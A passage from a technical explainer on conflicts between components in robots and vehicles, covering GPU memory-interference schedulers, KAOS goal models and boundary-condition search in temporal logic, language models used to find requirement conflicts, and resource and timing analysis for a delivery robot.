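Suppose a task has a deadline of 60 milliseconds and needs 40, including a safety margin, and each gigabyte of GPU traffic delays it by 5 milliseconds. The allowance is

(60 − 40) / 5 = 4 GB

Each layer of the language model reads about 0.386 GB, so the allowance lets the GPU run ten of the model's 36 layers during the task. Ripple releases the allowance gradually so that the GPU can't use it all at the start. Halfway through the expected running time, the GPU can have used up to 2 GB, enough for five layers.

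If several CPU tasks are running, Ripple counts each layer's traffic against all of their budgets, because the traffic delays them all. The task with the smallest remaining budget sets the limit. If that task has 1 GB left, the GPU may run two more layers and then has to pause until more of the budget becomes available or the task finishes.

Pausing between layers is essential. Zhang and Ma also tested a standard pause command, which is meant to stop the model whenever a CPU task is running but takes effect only after a complete pass through the layers. A pass takes about 70 milliseconds, longer than many of the tasks' deadlines, and in one test the worst-affected task still missed 84 percent of its deadlines.

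The next table gives results for one combination of three robot tasks, a language model and a model that interprets images. Each deadline is a multiple of the time within which a task finishes 99 percent of its runs when both models are idle. The missed deadlines are those of the worst-affected task.

| Deadline | Misses without Ripple | Misses with Ripple | Tokens per second without Ripple | Tokens per second with Ripple |
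|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 100% | 0.82% | 9.55 | 4.06 |
| 1.5 times | 99.72% | 0.78% | 9.55 | 7.00 |
| 2.0 times | 17.27% | 0.08% | 9.55 | 8.44 |

Ripple kept deadline misses below its target of 2 percent in all 28 combinations of tasks, models and deadlines, but it slowed the language model. With the tightest deadlines, the language model ran at less than half its normal speed. That may be acceptable for a robot chatting about travel plans, but not for one that needs the answer to decide its next step.

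Ripple can protect the tasks only from traffic it controls. When the GPU copied a large amount of data for three seconds outside Ripple's control, the tasks missed 3.2 to 3.7 percent of their deadlines over the whole test, and the image model missed 4 of 40. Ripple's predictions took up to 24 seconds to recover. Ripple handles gradual or repeated changes better. When extra CPU programs competed for memory, one task missed at most 1 percent of its deadlines, compared with more than 60 percent with Ripple's adjustments switched off.

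### The misses that remain

Slowing down the language model is harder when the robot depends on its answers. Mei and colleagues designed the EdgePace scheduler for machines in which camera programs supply the language model's input and the model's answers guide the machine's next action. The camera programs must finish within a few hundredths of a second, while the language model has a few seconds before the scene may have changed too much for its answer to be useful.

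Neither of two standard scheduling rules worked well for both the cameras and the language model. When the Orin Nano processed work in order of arrival, the cameras missed only 3.6 percent of their deadlines, but all the language model's answers came too late. When it ran the shortest job first, the language model was fast enough, but the cameras missed 15.6 percent of their deadlines.

EdgePace divides the language model's work into pieces that mostly take less than 5 milliseconds. Before each piece, it estimates the risk to the camera programs from their spare time, their demand for data and the time they spend waiting for memory. If the risk is high, it pauses the language model and checks again every millisecond. But if the language model's answer is about to become too old, EdgePace lets it continue regardless of the risk.

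| Computer and task | Misses without EdgePace | Misses with EdgePace | Language model's speed retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 13 phone, four cameras | 66.8% | 5.8% | 90.4% |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super, four cameras | 18.3% | 7.7% | 71.5% |
| Jetson Thor, robot arm | 23.0% | 7.5% | 98.5% |
| Jetson AGX Orin, robot arm | 7.5% | 0.3% | 93.4% |

At 30 images a second, a miss rate of 7.7 percent means more than two late results every second. The robot arm missed no deadlines when it ran without a language model, so sharing caused all of the 7.5 percent miss rate on Jetson Thor. The rule that lets the model continue when its answer is about to expire may cause some of these misses. EdgePace also can't take back work that the GPU has already started.

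Unlike most researchers, Mei and colleagues checked how the misses affected the machine's decisions. In a lighter test with three cameras, a program had to repeatedly choose the part of the scene with the most activity. Because it sometimes had to use old information, it chose the wrong part 91 times when it ran beside an unmanaged language model and 50 times with EdgePace.

In the arm experiment, Mei and colleagues had a simulated arm follow a target moving in a circle and measured how far the target had moved from the position the controller was using. EdgePace removed 50 to 71 percent of the error the language model had added. The total error fell by only 5 to 17 percent, because most of it was present even when the arm's software ran alone on the computer.

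## Finding conflicts by comparing goals

Schedulers such as EdgePace manage competition that has already begun, but a goal model may reveal problems earlier. According to Kästner and colleagues, engineers often compare components by hand, one pair at a time, and in the 1990s researchers held contests to find interactions in written requirements. Requirements engineers have precisely defined what counts as a conflict between goals, and programs can now search for conflicts that fit the definition.

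### Goal models

The best-known way to write such a list is KAOS, a method that the requirements engineer Axel van Lamsweerde and others developed in the 1990s. A KAOS goal is something the system should achieve, and the system includes people and devices as well as software. Engineers split each goal into simpler subgoals. They stop when they can make a single agent responsible for each subgoal, as Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification*. An agent can be a component, a device or a person.

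Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, give a small goal model for a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing.

| Type of entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Pedestrians can cross safely |
| Subgoal for the perception component | Always detect a pedestrian crossing |
| Subgoal for the braking component | Always brake at a pedestrian crossing |
| Environment assumption | The crossing is visible |
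| Soft goal | Brake smoothly |
| Obstacle to the soft goal | Emergency braking |

The two subgoals ensure safe crossing only if the crossing is visible, so the assumption that it is visible belongs to D in the formula D, S ⊨ R. A soft goal is one the car should meet as well as possible, with no fixed point at which it is achieved. An obstacle is a condition that can prevent the system from meeting a goal. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) observes that the goals and assumptions engineers write down are often "too ideal" and will sometimes fail. Engineers therefore ask what could make each goal or assumption in the model fail.

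A conflict involves at least two goals, but an obstacle can prevent even a single goal from being met. Thick fog, for example, hides the crossing whether or not the car is also supposed to brake smoothly.

### A conflict that depends on the situation

Some goals contradict each other in every situation, such as keeping a door always locked and always open. Others are compatible most of the time. van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, dealt with the second case by adding a boundary condition B, a description of the circumstances in which the goals collide. With D for the environment assumptions and G₁ to Gₙ for the goals, B has to pass three tests:

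- D, B and all the goals together are inconsistent, which means that they can't all be true.
- Dropping any one goal removes the inconsistency.
- B says more than "at least one of the goals fails", which would be inconsistent with any set of goals.

The second test also ensures that B can occur. If B contradicted the environment assumptions, dropping a goal would not help.

Suppose one component of a car has the goal "stop before a pedestrian" and another has the goal "never brake harder than is comfortable". The car drives at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and comfortable braking is at most 2 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, the distance it needs to stop is

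v² / (2a) = 15² / (2 × 2) = 56 m

Suppose also that the brakes can't slow the car by more than 7.5 metres per second squared, which gives a shortest stopping distance of 15 metres. If a pedestrian appears closer than that, the car can't meet both goals.

| Pedestrian appears at | Braking needed to stop | What the car can do |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 1.4 m/s² | Meet both goals |
| 40 m | 2.8 m/s² | Meet either goal, but not both |
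| 10 m | 11.3 m/s² | Not stop in time, however hard it brakes |

"A pedestrian appears within 56 metres" passes all three tests. At 40 metres, for example, the car can stop if it gives up comfort. If it gives up stopping instead, it can brake gently and reach the pedestrian at 29 km/h, a terrible but consistent outcome. "A pedestrian appears within 15 metres" fails the second test because the car cannot stop in time even without the comfort goal, which makes this condition an obstacle to stopping.

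The calculation also suggests ways to resolve the conflict. Engineers can weaken the comfort goal so that it doesn't apply when a pedestrian is in danger. They can also make the car slow down where people may step out suddenly. If parked vans hide pedestrians until they are 20 metres away, the car can stop comfortably from any speed up to

√(2 × 2 × 20) = 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h

The best way to resolve a conflict between people's needs may differ from street to street. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) proposes collecting these needs for the whole area where a car will operate, but resolving conflicts separately for each scenario.

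### Searching for boundary conditions

To let a program do the search, engineers write the goals in linear temporal logic. It adds symbols for time to ordinary logic: □ means "always", ◇ means "at some point" and ○ means "at the next moment". The standard example is a pump in a mine. With h for high water, m for methane and p for a running pump, the goals are

□(h → ○p)

□(m → ○¬p)

The first requires the pump to run after the water gets high, to prevent a flood. The second requires it to be off after methane appears, to prevent an explosion. A simple consistency check finds nothing wrong, because both goals hold if high water and methane never occur together. The boundary condition is that at some point they do:

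◇(h ∧ m)

One remedy is to weaken the first goal to □((h ∧ ¬m) → ○p), so that the pump no longer has to run when there is methane. This risks flooding to avoid an explosion.

Most search programs produce a candidate formula and check it against the three tests using a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true. Degiovanni and colleagues searched with a genetic algorithm, which starts with fragments of the goals and assumptions, combines and changes them at random, and keeps the formulas that come closest to passing. In a model of a railway crossing, for example, it can join "the gate is open" to "a train is crossing".

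Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm*, noticed that many boundary conditions differ by only a symbol or two. Their program, LOGION, therefore moves from one formula to a slightly altered one. They compared it with the genetic algorithm on 16 specifications, giving each program an hour per run. The table shows the average number of boundary conditions each program found for four of the specifications.

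| Specification | Goals | Genetic algorithm | LOGION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine pump | 2 | 75 | 27,112 |
| Railway crossing | 2 | 60 | 17,912 |
| Telephone | 2 | 155 | 12,408 |
| AMBA, a data bus for computer chips | 21 | 0 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues reduced the mine pump's 27,112 conditions to about 27 by removing every one that a more general condition covered, and an engineer may need only ◇(h ∧ m). *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (2021) also removes conditions that describe the same underlying conflict in different words.

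The failure on AMBA shows how the amount of computation grows with the number of goals. Checking one candidate takes one solver call for the first test, one per goal for the second and two for the third. For AMBA, that makes 24 calls per candidate, each with a long formula. The failure seems to be at least partly due to limited computing time, since the genetic algorithm and an older method found 165 boundary conditions for AMBA in a separate 24-hour search with ten runs in parallel.

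Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals*, made the search more than 1,000 times faster by building candidates directly from the negated goals. Most of the results were useless to an engineer, though. In a model of a lift, one of them amounted to "somebody calls the lift and the door never opens, or the door opens between floors". This describes two failures but doesn't explain what would force the lift into one of them. A helpful boundary condition is "there is a call, but the lift never reaches the floor", because opening the door then breaks one goal and keeping it shut breaks the other. It also reveals a missing goal, that the lift should go to the floor where somebody called it. Xia and colleagues wrote a second, slower program that looks for these more readable conditions.

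They also proved that a conflict among many goals always reduces to a conflict between two of them, provided that the remaining goals are added to the assumptions about the environment. Suppose a robot must make each of three deliveries within an hour of the order, and each takes 25 minutes. If the orders arrive together, it can make any two of the deliveries on time, but not all three. Comparing the deliveries two at a time will miss this conflict unless the engineer also assumes that the third will be made on time. If each of Apollo's 28 learned models had one goal, there would be only 378 pairs to check, but every check would involve all 28 goals.

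Researchers have applied the same idea to legal and ethical rules. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) uses the term "situational conflict" for rules that contradict each other only in certain circumstances that can actually occur. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a machine is monitoring a patient outdoors when the patient's consent changes. Continuing would violate the new consent, but stopping would violate the goal of monitoring vital signs. The search tool found the conflict and identified the rules responsible.

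### Goals that a component only usually meets

A KAOS model assigns each final subgoal to an agent that guarantees it, but a learned detector can't guarantee that it will recognise every pedestrian. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) cites earlier research noting that KAOS has no systematic way to make a component responsible for a goal that it meets only with some probability.

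Writing probabilities into the goals changes what counts as a conflict. Suppose the car may fail to stop in a fraction e₁ of its encounters with pedestrians, and may brake uncomfortably in a fraction e₂. At least one of the two original goals fails whenever B occurs, so the car can stay within both allowances only if

P(B) ≤ e₁ + e₂

If e₁ is 0.1 percent and e₂ is 2 percent, the goals are compatible in a suburb where pedestrians appear within the comfortable stopping distance in 1 percent of encounters, but they conflict in a city centre where this happens in 5 percent. Engineers therefore have to measure how often B occurs before they can tell whether the goals conflict.

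A learned detector also affects when B occurs. Suppose a pedestrian is in plain view 80 metres ahead, far enough for a comfortable stop, but the detector takes two seconds to recognise her. The car travels 30 metres in that time, leaving 50, which is too few for a comfortable stop, so the goals conflict. False alarms create conflicts where there is no pedestrian. A detector that is wrong about one image in 10,000 and processes 30 images a second raises about 11 false alarms an hour. If each one required a response, the car would repeatedly have to either brake hard for no reason or ignore its detector. Nobody can list the images that a detector will get wrong, although an engineer can state the physical boundary condition in metres.

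The training objective may also differ from the goal in the model. In the two-camera driving system, the test for the upstream model rewarded accurate disparities, while the car detector needed accurate depths. Sometimes training even settles a conflict without anybody noticing. Suppose developers train a braking controller with a penalty of 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 1 for braking hard. If braking hard would prevent a collision that otherwise has probability p, the controller gets the lower expected penalty by braking hard only when

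1,000p > 1

The controller will therefore allow a collision risk of up to 0.1 percent to keep braking comfortable. The goal model still contains "stop before a pedestrian" and "never brake harder than is comfortable", but neither entry shows how the controller has learned to trade safety against comfort.

### Two proposals from 2026

Bennaceur and colleagues propose REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail), which begins with observed failures instead of formulas. Engineers repeat three steps:

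1. A program generates traffic scenes by combining options such as an adult or a child, a walking direction, and clear weather or fog. The car drives through each scene in a simulator, which records when it breaks a goal.
2. The engineers group similar failures and add each group to the goal model as an obstacle, such as "pedestrian too small".
3. They change the training data, the learned model, the software around it or the goals themselves, and test again.

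A test of this approach used a simulated car whose only learned component was a pedestrian detector, YOLOv5. The car's braking controller followed fixed rules. At first, the detector's confidence scores for children were never high enough to trigger braking.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger version of the detector | Better score on a standard test, but still late braking at short distances |
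| Retraining on 1,000 examples of children | Collisions in the scenes that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Retraining on 50 examples from failed tests | Almost no improvement |
| Braking gently from 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |

The 8 percent is 2 collisions in 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 percent. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger detector's late braking to its longer running time. But the larger detector took only 1.6 milliseconds more per image, and a car at 15 metres per second moves 2.4 centimetres in that time, so something else probably contributed.

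One of the changes exposed a conflict similar to the one in the braking example. When the researchers adjusted the detector and its thresholds to miss fewer children, the car braked more often when it didn't need to, which made the ride less smooth. They don't report how often this happened, and they leave measuring braking smoothness to future work. Gentle braking at 30 percent confidence may well have the same drawback.

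The evaluation has other limits, which Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge. They grouped the failures by hand, no outside engineers or road users took part, and they didn't compare REAL with another method. Retraining on pictures of children would presumably have helped even without a goal model. The goal model adds a link from the failure to a goal and an assumption, but the experiment doesn't measure how useful that link is.

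Almohammadi and colleagues are concerned with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out actions by themselves. Their method, MS-RGR, adds to a KAOS model a score that estimates how much a user would regret letting the agent carry on:

score = persistence × sensitivity / trust, up to a maximum of 1

Persistence increases with every prompt the agent sends. Sensitivity is higher if the user responds slowly, refuses or gives up, and trust decreases as high scores accumulate. In one example, a care home resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a prompt instead of the expected 5. After two unanswered prompts the score is about 0.27, and the agent continues as normal. After five it is 0.56, just below the threshold of 0.6 at which the agent must switch to a safer action. Above a second threshold, a person takes over. Engineers set both thresholds before deployment, so they decide in advance when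 the agent will weaken or abandon a goal.

None of 100 simulated runs with MS-RGR ended in an undetected failure, compared with 96 percent of runs with a method that reacts only to surprising sensor readings. The comparison is weak because the test froze the sensor, which removed the only signal the other method uses.

Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the score to records of seven language models responding to AgentHarm, a set of 208 tasks that test whether an agent refuses harmful requests. It would have raised the share of blocked tasks from 84.1 to 90.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 95.5 to 100 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, but would have made no difference for the other five. The researchers assigned a severity to each category of harm for this calculation, whereas a working agent would have to judge the severity itself.

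Neither study involves two learned components with conflicting goals, a situation that does occur in mobile radio networks.

### What somebody has to write down

A search for boundary conditions can use only the goals and physical facts it is given. The two target temperatures are enough to find the conflict between the heater and the cooler. Finding the conflict between the heater and the window also requires D to include the fact that an open window cools the room. The search would find the case in which a robot vacuum cleaner unlocked a patio door only if an engineer had written down that vacuum cleaners set off motion sensors. A solver given only the app descriptions would miss most such side effects, as the automatic analysis in the smart-home tests did.

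Goals can also be missing, as with the endlessly circulating holiday note, and a search can't find conflicts with a goal that nobody has written down.

Even existing requirements may be hard to turn into logic. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026) points out that industrial documents often leave the timing implicit. A phrase such as "switches from … to" implies that something must happen at the next moment, but an engineer has to recognise this and add the ○ operator.

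Engineers also can't tell from a boundary condition how often it will occur. "A pedestrian appears within 56 metres" passes the three tests on both a shopping street and a motorway. *ACoRe* (2023) describes a separate stage in which engineers are supposed to rank the conflicts by likelihood and severity before deciding what to do about them. They have to get the likelihood from traffic records, trials or somebody's judgement.

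### Language models as conflict finders

Language models could take over some of the writing and reading. In one approach, a model translates requirements into logic and a solver looks for contradictions. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SAT-LLM, a system of this type, found 83 percent of the real conflicts (its recall) and that every conflict it reported was real (100 percent precision), a better result than ChatGPT alone achieved.

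The translation can introduce errors. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes a similar system that uses small language models. In one test, the requirement was that the system should never grant a request, but a model translated it to mean that there should never be a request. The solver correctly reported a contradiction, but for the wrong reason. Such reports can help engineers catch bad translations if they check the formulas, but without that check they may change a requirement that was fine.

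Other studies use a language model to assess the text directly. The table includes two related tasks because few recent studies test for conflicts between requirements. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

| Task | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find conflicting requirements | SAT-LLM | Precision 100%, recall 83% |
| Find ambiguities, conflicts and inconsistencies in requirements | GPT-4 | Precision 41–61% |
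| Find conflicts within a user's instructions | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | F1 87.3% |
| Find flaws in single requirements | Claude Opus 4.7 | Recall 33%, with 11% false alarms |

*Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) cites the GPT-4 result, which is from 2024. The result for user instructions comes from *ConInstruct* (2025), where GPT-4o scored 84.9 percent and random guessing scored 49.4 percent. Instructions to a chatbot are usually short and complete, so conflicts in them are probably easier to find than conflicts in a car's requirements.

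The last row comes from Shefa and colleagues' own experiment, in which models checked 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station against nine quality criteria. Experts had found flaws in about 26 percent of the 117 combinations. Claude Opus 4.7 typically found a third of these flaws and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the sound combinations, so only about half of its reports were right. It almost always missed requirements that were unnecessary or incorrect, which take engineering judgement to spot. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones. The best Anthropic model found 47 percent of the flaws.

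False alarms matter more when real conflicts are rare. Suppose a model examines 378 pairs of components, ten of which conflict. If it finds 80 percent of the conflicts and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless pairs, it reports 8 real conflicts and about 37 false ones. An engineer can check about 45 pairs more easily than 378, but the model has missed two conflicts.

Giving the reports to a person doesn't necessarily improve the result. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), 34 students looked for defects in the requirements of two video games, once with ChatGPT and once without. The defects included contradictions between two requirements. The students were less accurate with ChatGPT and no faster. They were beginners and used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so experienced engineers with a newer model might do better.

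The test sets also tend to leave out conflicts that depend on the situation. In *Towards Energy-aware Requirements Dependency Classification* (2026), models must label two requirements as conflicting if they can't both be satisfied at the same time, and as neutral if they describe different, unrelated or independent behaviour. Neither label fits "stop before a pedestrian" and "never brake harder than is comfortable". These requirements are closely related, and a car can satisfy both until somebody steps into the road 40 metres ahead.

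## Finding conflicts by listing shared resources

A goal model for a delivery robot might contain "answer the customer's questions" and "keep the obstacle map up to date". A search for boundary conditions would find no conflict between these goals, because the components that carry them out conflict only when they use the same memory, and neither goal mentions memory. A resource model can reveal the conflict because it lists what each component reads, changes or uses up. Kästner and colleagues mention a smart switch that controls a space heater's power supply. The two devices may have unrelated purposes, but an entry for the power supply would show that the switch controls something the heater needs.

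### From a list to a set of links

An engineer can build and search a resource model in four steps:

1. For each component, list what it reads, what it changes and what it uses up, with amounts where possible.
2. Link two components if they touch the same item, unless both only read it.
3. Add known physical effects as further links. For example, link a fan to a speech recogniser if the microphone can pick up the fan's noise.
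4. Inspect each pair of components that a path of links joins, starting with the shortest paths.

*Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019) applies the exception in step 2 to program code. Two features that only read a shared variable don't interact, but they may if one of them assigns it a new value. Two programs that read the same map leave it unchanged, but both use memory bandwidth, so the list needs a separate entry for the hardware resources each component uses.

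The engineer checks each resource according to its type. A steering actuator is an exclusive resource, which can carry out commands from only one component at a time, so the engineer checks whether two components might command it at the same moment. Memory bandwidth is divisible, so the engineer adds up the demands and compares the total with the supply. Room temperature is a quantity that components both sense and change. It has no capacity limit, so the engineer identifies which components raise or lower it, by how much, and which others respond.

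Whether several applications can use a resource at once can depend on how engineers set up the machine. In *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), Lesage, Boniol and colleagues distinguish accelerator chips that one application uses at a time from those that several can use at once. A GPU can work either way. Reserving it for one application simplifies the analysis considerably but reduces performance. Even then, the GPU may share its main memory with the CPU.

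### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot delivers chilled food along pavements. Its pedestrian detector runs on a chip inside the camera, and its two steering programs run on a small control chip. The obstacle mapper shares the main computer with a language model that serves as a speech assistant. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Component | Reads | Changes | Uses up |
|---|---|---|---|
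| Obstacle mapper | Laser scans | Obstacle map | Main memory: 1.5 GB, 20 times a second; 15 W |
| Pedestrian detector | Camera images | Pedestrian positions | Camera chip; 5 W |
| Path follower | Obstacle map, destination | Steering, speed | Control chip: 20 ms in every 50 ms; 100 W with the motors |
| Pedestrian avoider | Pedestrian positions | Steering | Control chip: 6 ms in every 20 ms; 5 W |
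| Speech assistant | Microphone | Loudspeaker | GPU; main memory: 15 GB per token, 12 tokens a second; 55 W |
| Cargo cooler | Cargo temperature | Cargo temperature | 40 W |

All six components draw on the battery, so step 2 links all 15 pairs. Together the components need 220 watts. If the battery can deliver 400 watts and holds 1,100 watt-hours, it can supply them for five hours, which is enough for a four-hour shift. The engineer can then set the battery links aside until somebody adds a component or lengthens the shift.

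The engineer also knows of three physical effects. The GPU, which only the speech assistant uses, warms the cargo box, the cooler's fan is audible to the microphone, and sharp turns blur the camera images. Six linked pairs remain:

| Pair | What links them |
|---|---|
| Path follower and pedestrian avoider | Steering, control chip |
| Obstacle mapper and speech assistant | Main memory |
| Speech assistant and cargo cooler | GPU heat, fan noise |
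| Path follower and pedestrian detector | Blurred images |
| Pedestrian avoider and pedestrian detector | Pedestrian positions, blurred images |
| Obstacle mapper and path follower | Obstacle map |

The first pair needs a resolution rule, because the path follower may steer right around a bin while the avoider steers left around a person. The last pair is an intended connection and may need no action. The avoider and the detector form a loop that is easy to overlook. When the avoider swerves away from a pedestrian, the image blurs, the detector loses her, and the avoider steers back towards her. Testing the detector on recorded images would not reveal this loop.

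Longer paths produce more candidates. For example, the speech assistant may delay the obstacle mapper, so that the path follower steers by an old map. Allowing one component in between adds four pairs, for a total of ten. With no limit on path length, all 15 pairs are connected, even in a robot this small, so the search would not help the engineer decide where to look.

### Adding up memory traffic

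Suppose the main memory can deliver 200 GB/s. The demand is

12 × 15 + 20 × 1.5 = 210 GB/s

This demand exceeds the supply, so the table shows a conflict. If the speech assistant produces only 10 tokens a second, demand falls to 180 GB/s and the robot passes the check.

The pass may be unreliable, because programs can't use all of a memory's nominal bandwidth. On a computer with a nominal 273 GB/s, Zhang and Ma achieved 190 to 257 GB/s, or 70 to 94 percent, depending on the pattern of reading and writing. The same share of 200 GB/s is 139 to 188 GB/s, so 180 GB/s might or might not fit.

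Even a memory that really delivers 200 GB/s can make the obstacle map late. At 10 tokens a second, the speech assistant needs to read 15 GB every 100 milliseconds. If it reads the 15 GB in one burst at full speed, the burst lasts 75 milliseconds. Each obstacle map needs 7.5 milliseconds of memory time and must be ready before the next one starts, 50 milliseconds after its own start. The next table shows when each job finishes if the memory finishes serving one component before starting on the other.

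| Job | Deadline | Assistant goes first | Mapper goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 50 ms | 82.5 ms (late) | 7.5 ms |
| Second map | 100 ms | 90 ms | 57.5 ms |
| Token | 100 ms | 75 ms | 90 ms |

In both cases the memory moves 18 GB in 100 milliseconds, an average of 180 GB/s, but half the maps are late in one case and none are late in the other. The average doesn't show the 75-millisecond burst or which component goes first.

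Real memory alternates between requests, so the outcome will usually lie somewhere between these extremes.

### Utilisation and response time

Timing analysis is the branch of engineering that deals with such questions. Its simplest measure is utilisation, the share of time for which a resource is busy. If each run of a component occupies the resource for a time C and a new run starts every T, then

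utilisation = C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + …

For the robot's memory at 10 tokens a second, this is

75/100 + 7.5/50 = 0.90

If utilisation stays above 1, work piles up and components will miss deadlines. They can still miss deadlines when utilisation is below 1, as the late map shows.

A more informative measure is the worst-case response time R, the longest a component can take from the moment its run is due until it finishes, including any waiting. For components with fixed priorities on one processor, a standard equation gives

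R = C + the sum of ⌈R/T⌉ × C over all components with higher priority

The half-brackets mean rounding up, so ⌈R/T⌉ is the number of times that a more urgent component can start in the meantime. Because R is on both sides, engineers begin with R = C and recalculate until the result stops changing. On the robot's control chip, the pedestrian avoider has priority and needs 6 milliseconds in every 20. The path follower needs 20 milliseconds in every 50:

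20 + ⌈20/20⌉ × 6 = 26 ms

20 + ⌈26/20⌉ × 6 = 32 ms

20 + ⌈32/20⌉ × 6 = 32 ms

The path follower therefore takes at most 32 milliseconds. If the steering needs its command within 30 milliseconds, the command can be late even though the control chip is idle 30 percent of the time.

The equation assumes that the avoider can interrupt the path follower immediately. If it has to wait for the path follower to finish, the avoider's worst case rises from 6 to 26 milliseconds, and it misses its 20-millisecond deadline despite having the higher priority. Urgent programs on a GPU can face the same problem. *RTGPU* (Gheibi-Fetrat, Ahmadi-Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025), a survey of GPUs in real-time systems, lists work the processor can't interrupt as one of the main obstacles to predictable timing.

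### Worst-case times for neural networks

For a guarantee, C has to be the longest time that a run can take. Most of the difficulty in finding that time comes from the hardware. A neural network itself does much the same work for every input because, as *Hummingbird* (2026) observes, the steps of its calculation usually contain no branches or loops of variable length.

*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports running a network without such branches ten times on an NVIDIA chip. The first convolution took between 0.323 and 0.327 milliseconds in every run. The whole network took 24.3 milliseconds on average, but individual runs ranged from 16.3 to 54.0. Ten runs are too few to establish an upper limit, so another run could take longer than 54.0 milliseconds. Mei and colleagues also caution that the longest times they measured for pieces of a language model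 are estimates that a run may exceed.

To prove a limit on delay, engineers need an accurate model of the processor. For most commercial GPUs, Lesage and colleagues write, the rule the chip uses to assign work to its units is a matter of speculation. The delay can be large, since a single kernel can run for anywhere from a few microseconds to tens of milliseconds, according to *Hummingbird*.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism*, partly avoid the problem by controlling which kernels can run together. They group kernels that fit on the GPU together and make most later work wait for the current group. The worst-case time they calculate is up to 32.8 percent lower than with existing methods. But their analysis covers a single GPU task, so that worst-case time may not hold when a second model uses the same GPU.

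The CPU also adds variation in timing, because it normally has to detect each new sensor reading and then start the GPU's work. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) removed the CPU from this loop and had the GPU check for new camera images itself. In a camera-to-display system, the variation in total delay fell from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds, though these measurements don't prove an upper limit on the delay.

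Timing guarantees are easier to obtain on processors designed for them. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) calculates that the controller of a small racing car takes at most 82.83 milliseconds, within its deadline of 100 milliseconds. The controller runs on Patmos, a processor built for timing analysis, and the guarantee holds only if the neural network uses fixed-point arithmetic, a simplified way of handling fractions. *Work-in-Progress* (2024) notes that processors of this kind are much slower than GPUs. On *MultiVic* (2025), a newer design for neural networks, engineers can calculate the worst-case time for the whole chip from the worst cases of its parts. The only remaining source of timing variation is the main memory, the same resource that the obstacle mapper and the speech assistant compete for.

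Analysis tools also take time to support new chips. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026) calculated limits for a network layer by layer, but for a different chip from the one used in its measurements, which the analysis tool did not support. It therefore couldn't compare the limits with the measurements.

### Descriptions that already exist

Engineers would not have to write the whole table by hand if they could extract it from descriptions that developers already maintain. Kästner and colleagues suggest model cards, the short documents that developers publish with a model, as a starting point for structured and perhaps machine-readable descriptions. Robot developers often connect components with middleware, software that carries messages between programs. ROS 2, a common example, can list a running robot's components and the messages they exchange.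 Architecture description languages are notations for a system's programs, hardware and connections, and one of them, AADL, originated in aviation and has dedicated fields for timing.

| Description | Resource facts it holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Sometimes the model's size and the hardware it ran on | Memory traffic, deadlines, running time beside other programs |
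| ROS 2 graph | Who sends and receives each kind of message, sometimes the longest allowed gap between messages | Processor time, memory traffic |
| Holoscan application | Each component's inputs and outputs, with their size in bytes | Data that a component reads internally |
| AADL model | Periods, deadlines, execution times, and which processor or bus each program uses | Reliable values, unless engineers have measured or calculated them |

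Holoscan, the NVIDIA framework that Sinha and colleagues extended, gives the sizes of inputs and outputs in bytes, which are useful but can mislead. An image of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes up 8.3 MB at four bytes a pixel, so a camera that delivers 60 images a second sends about 0.5 GB/s. The delivery robot's speech assistant receives only a few words, but it reads 15 GB of its own weights for every token, so adding up the declared inputs and outputs would miss almost all of the memory traffic. None of the four descriptions routinely covers physical effects such as heat or noise.

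Finding dependencies is quick once the data exist. Vogelsang and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems*, analysed a BMW database that recorded which functions made up each of 94 vehicle features and which signals they exchanged. Their program took about three seconds to find 1,451 dependencies, or 17 percent of the 8,742 possible (counting each direction separately). When they asked BMW experts about a sample of 100, the experts had not known about 58 of them, but could explain 48 of those 58 after looking at the signals.

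This is good evidence that engineers can learn something new about their own system from a list. It doesn't show how many of the dependencies cause trouble, and most are presumably intended. Vogelsang and Fuhrmann also left out features that only share a function, because they couldn't tell from the database whether one feature's data affected the other.

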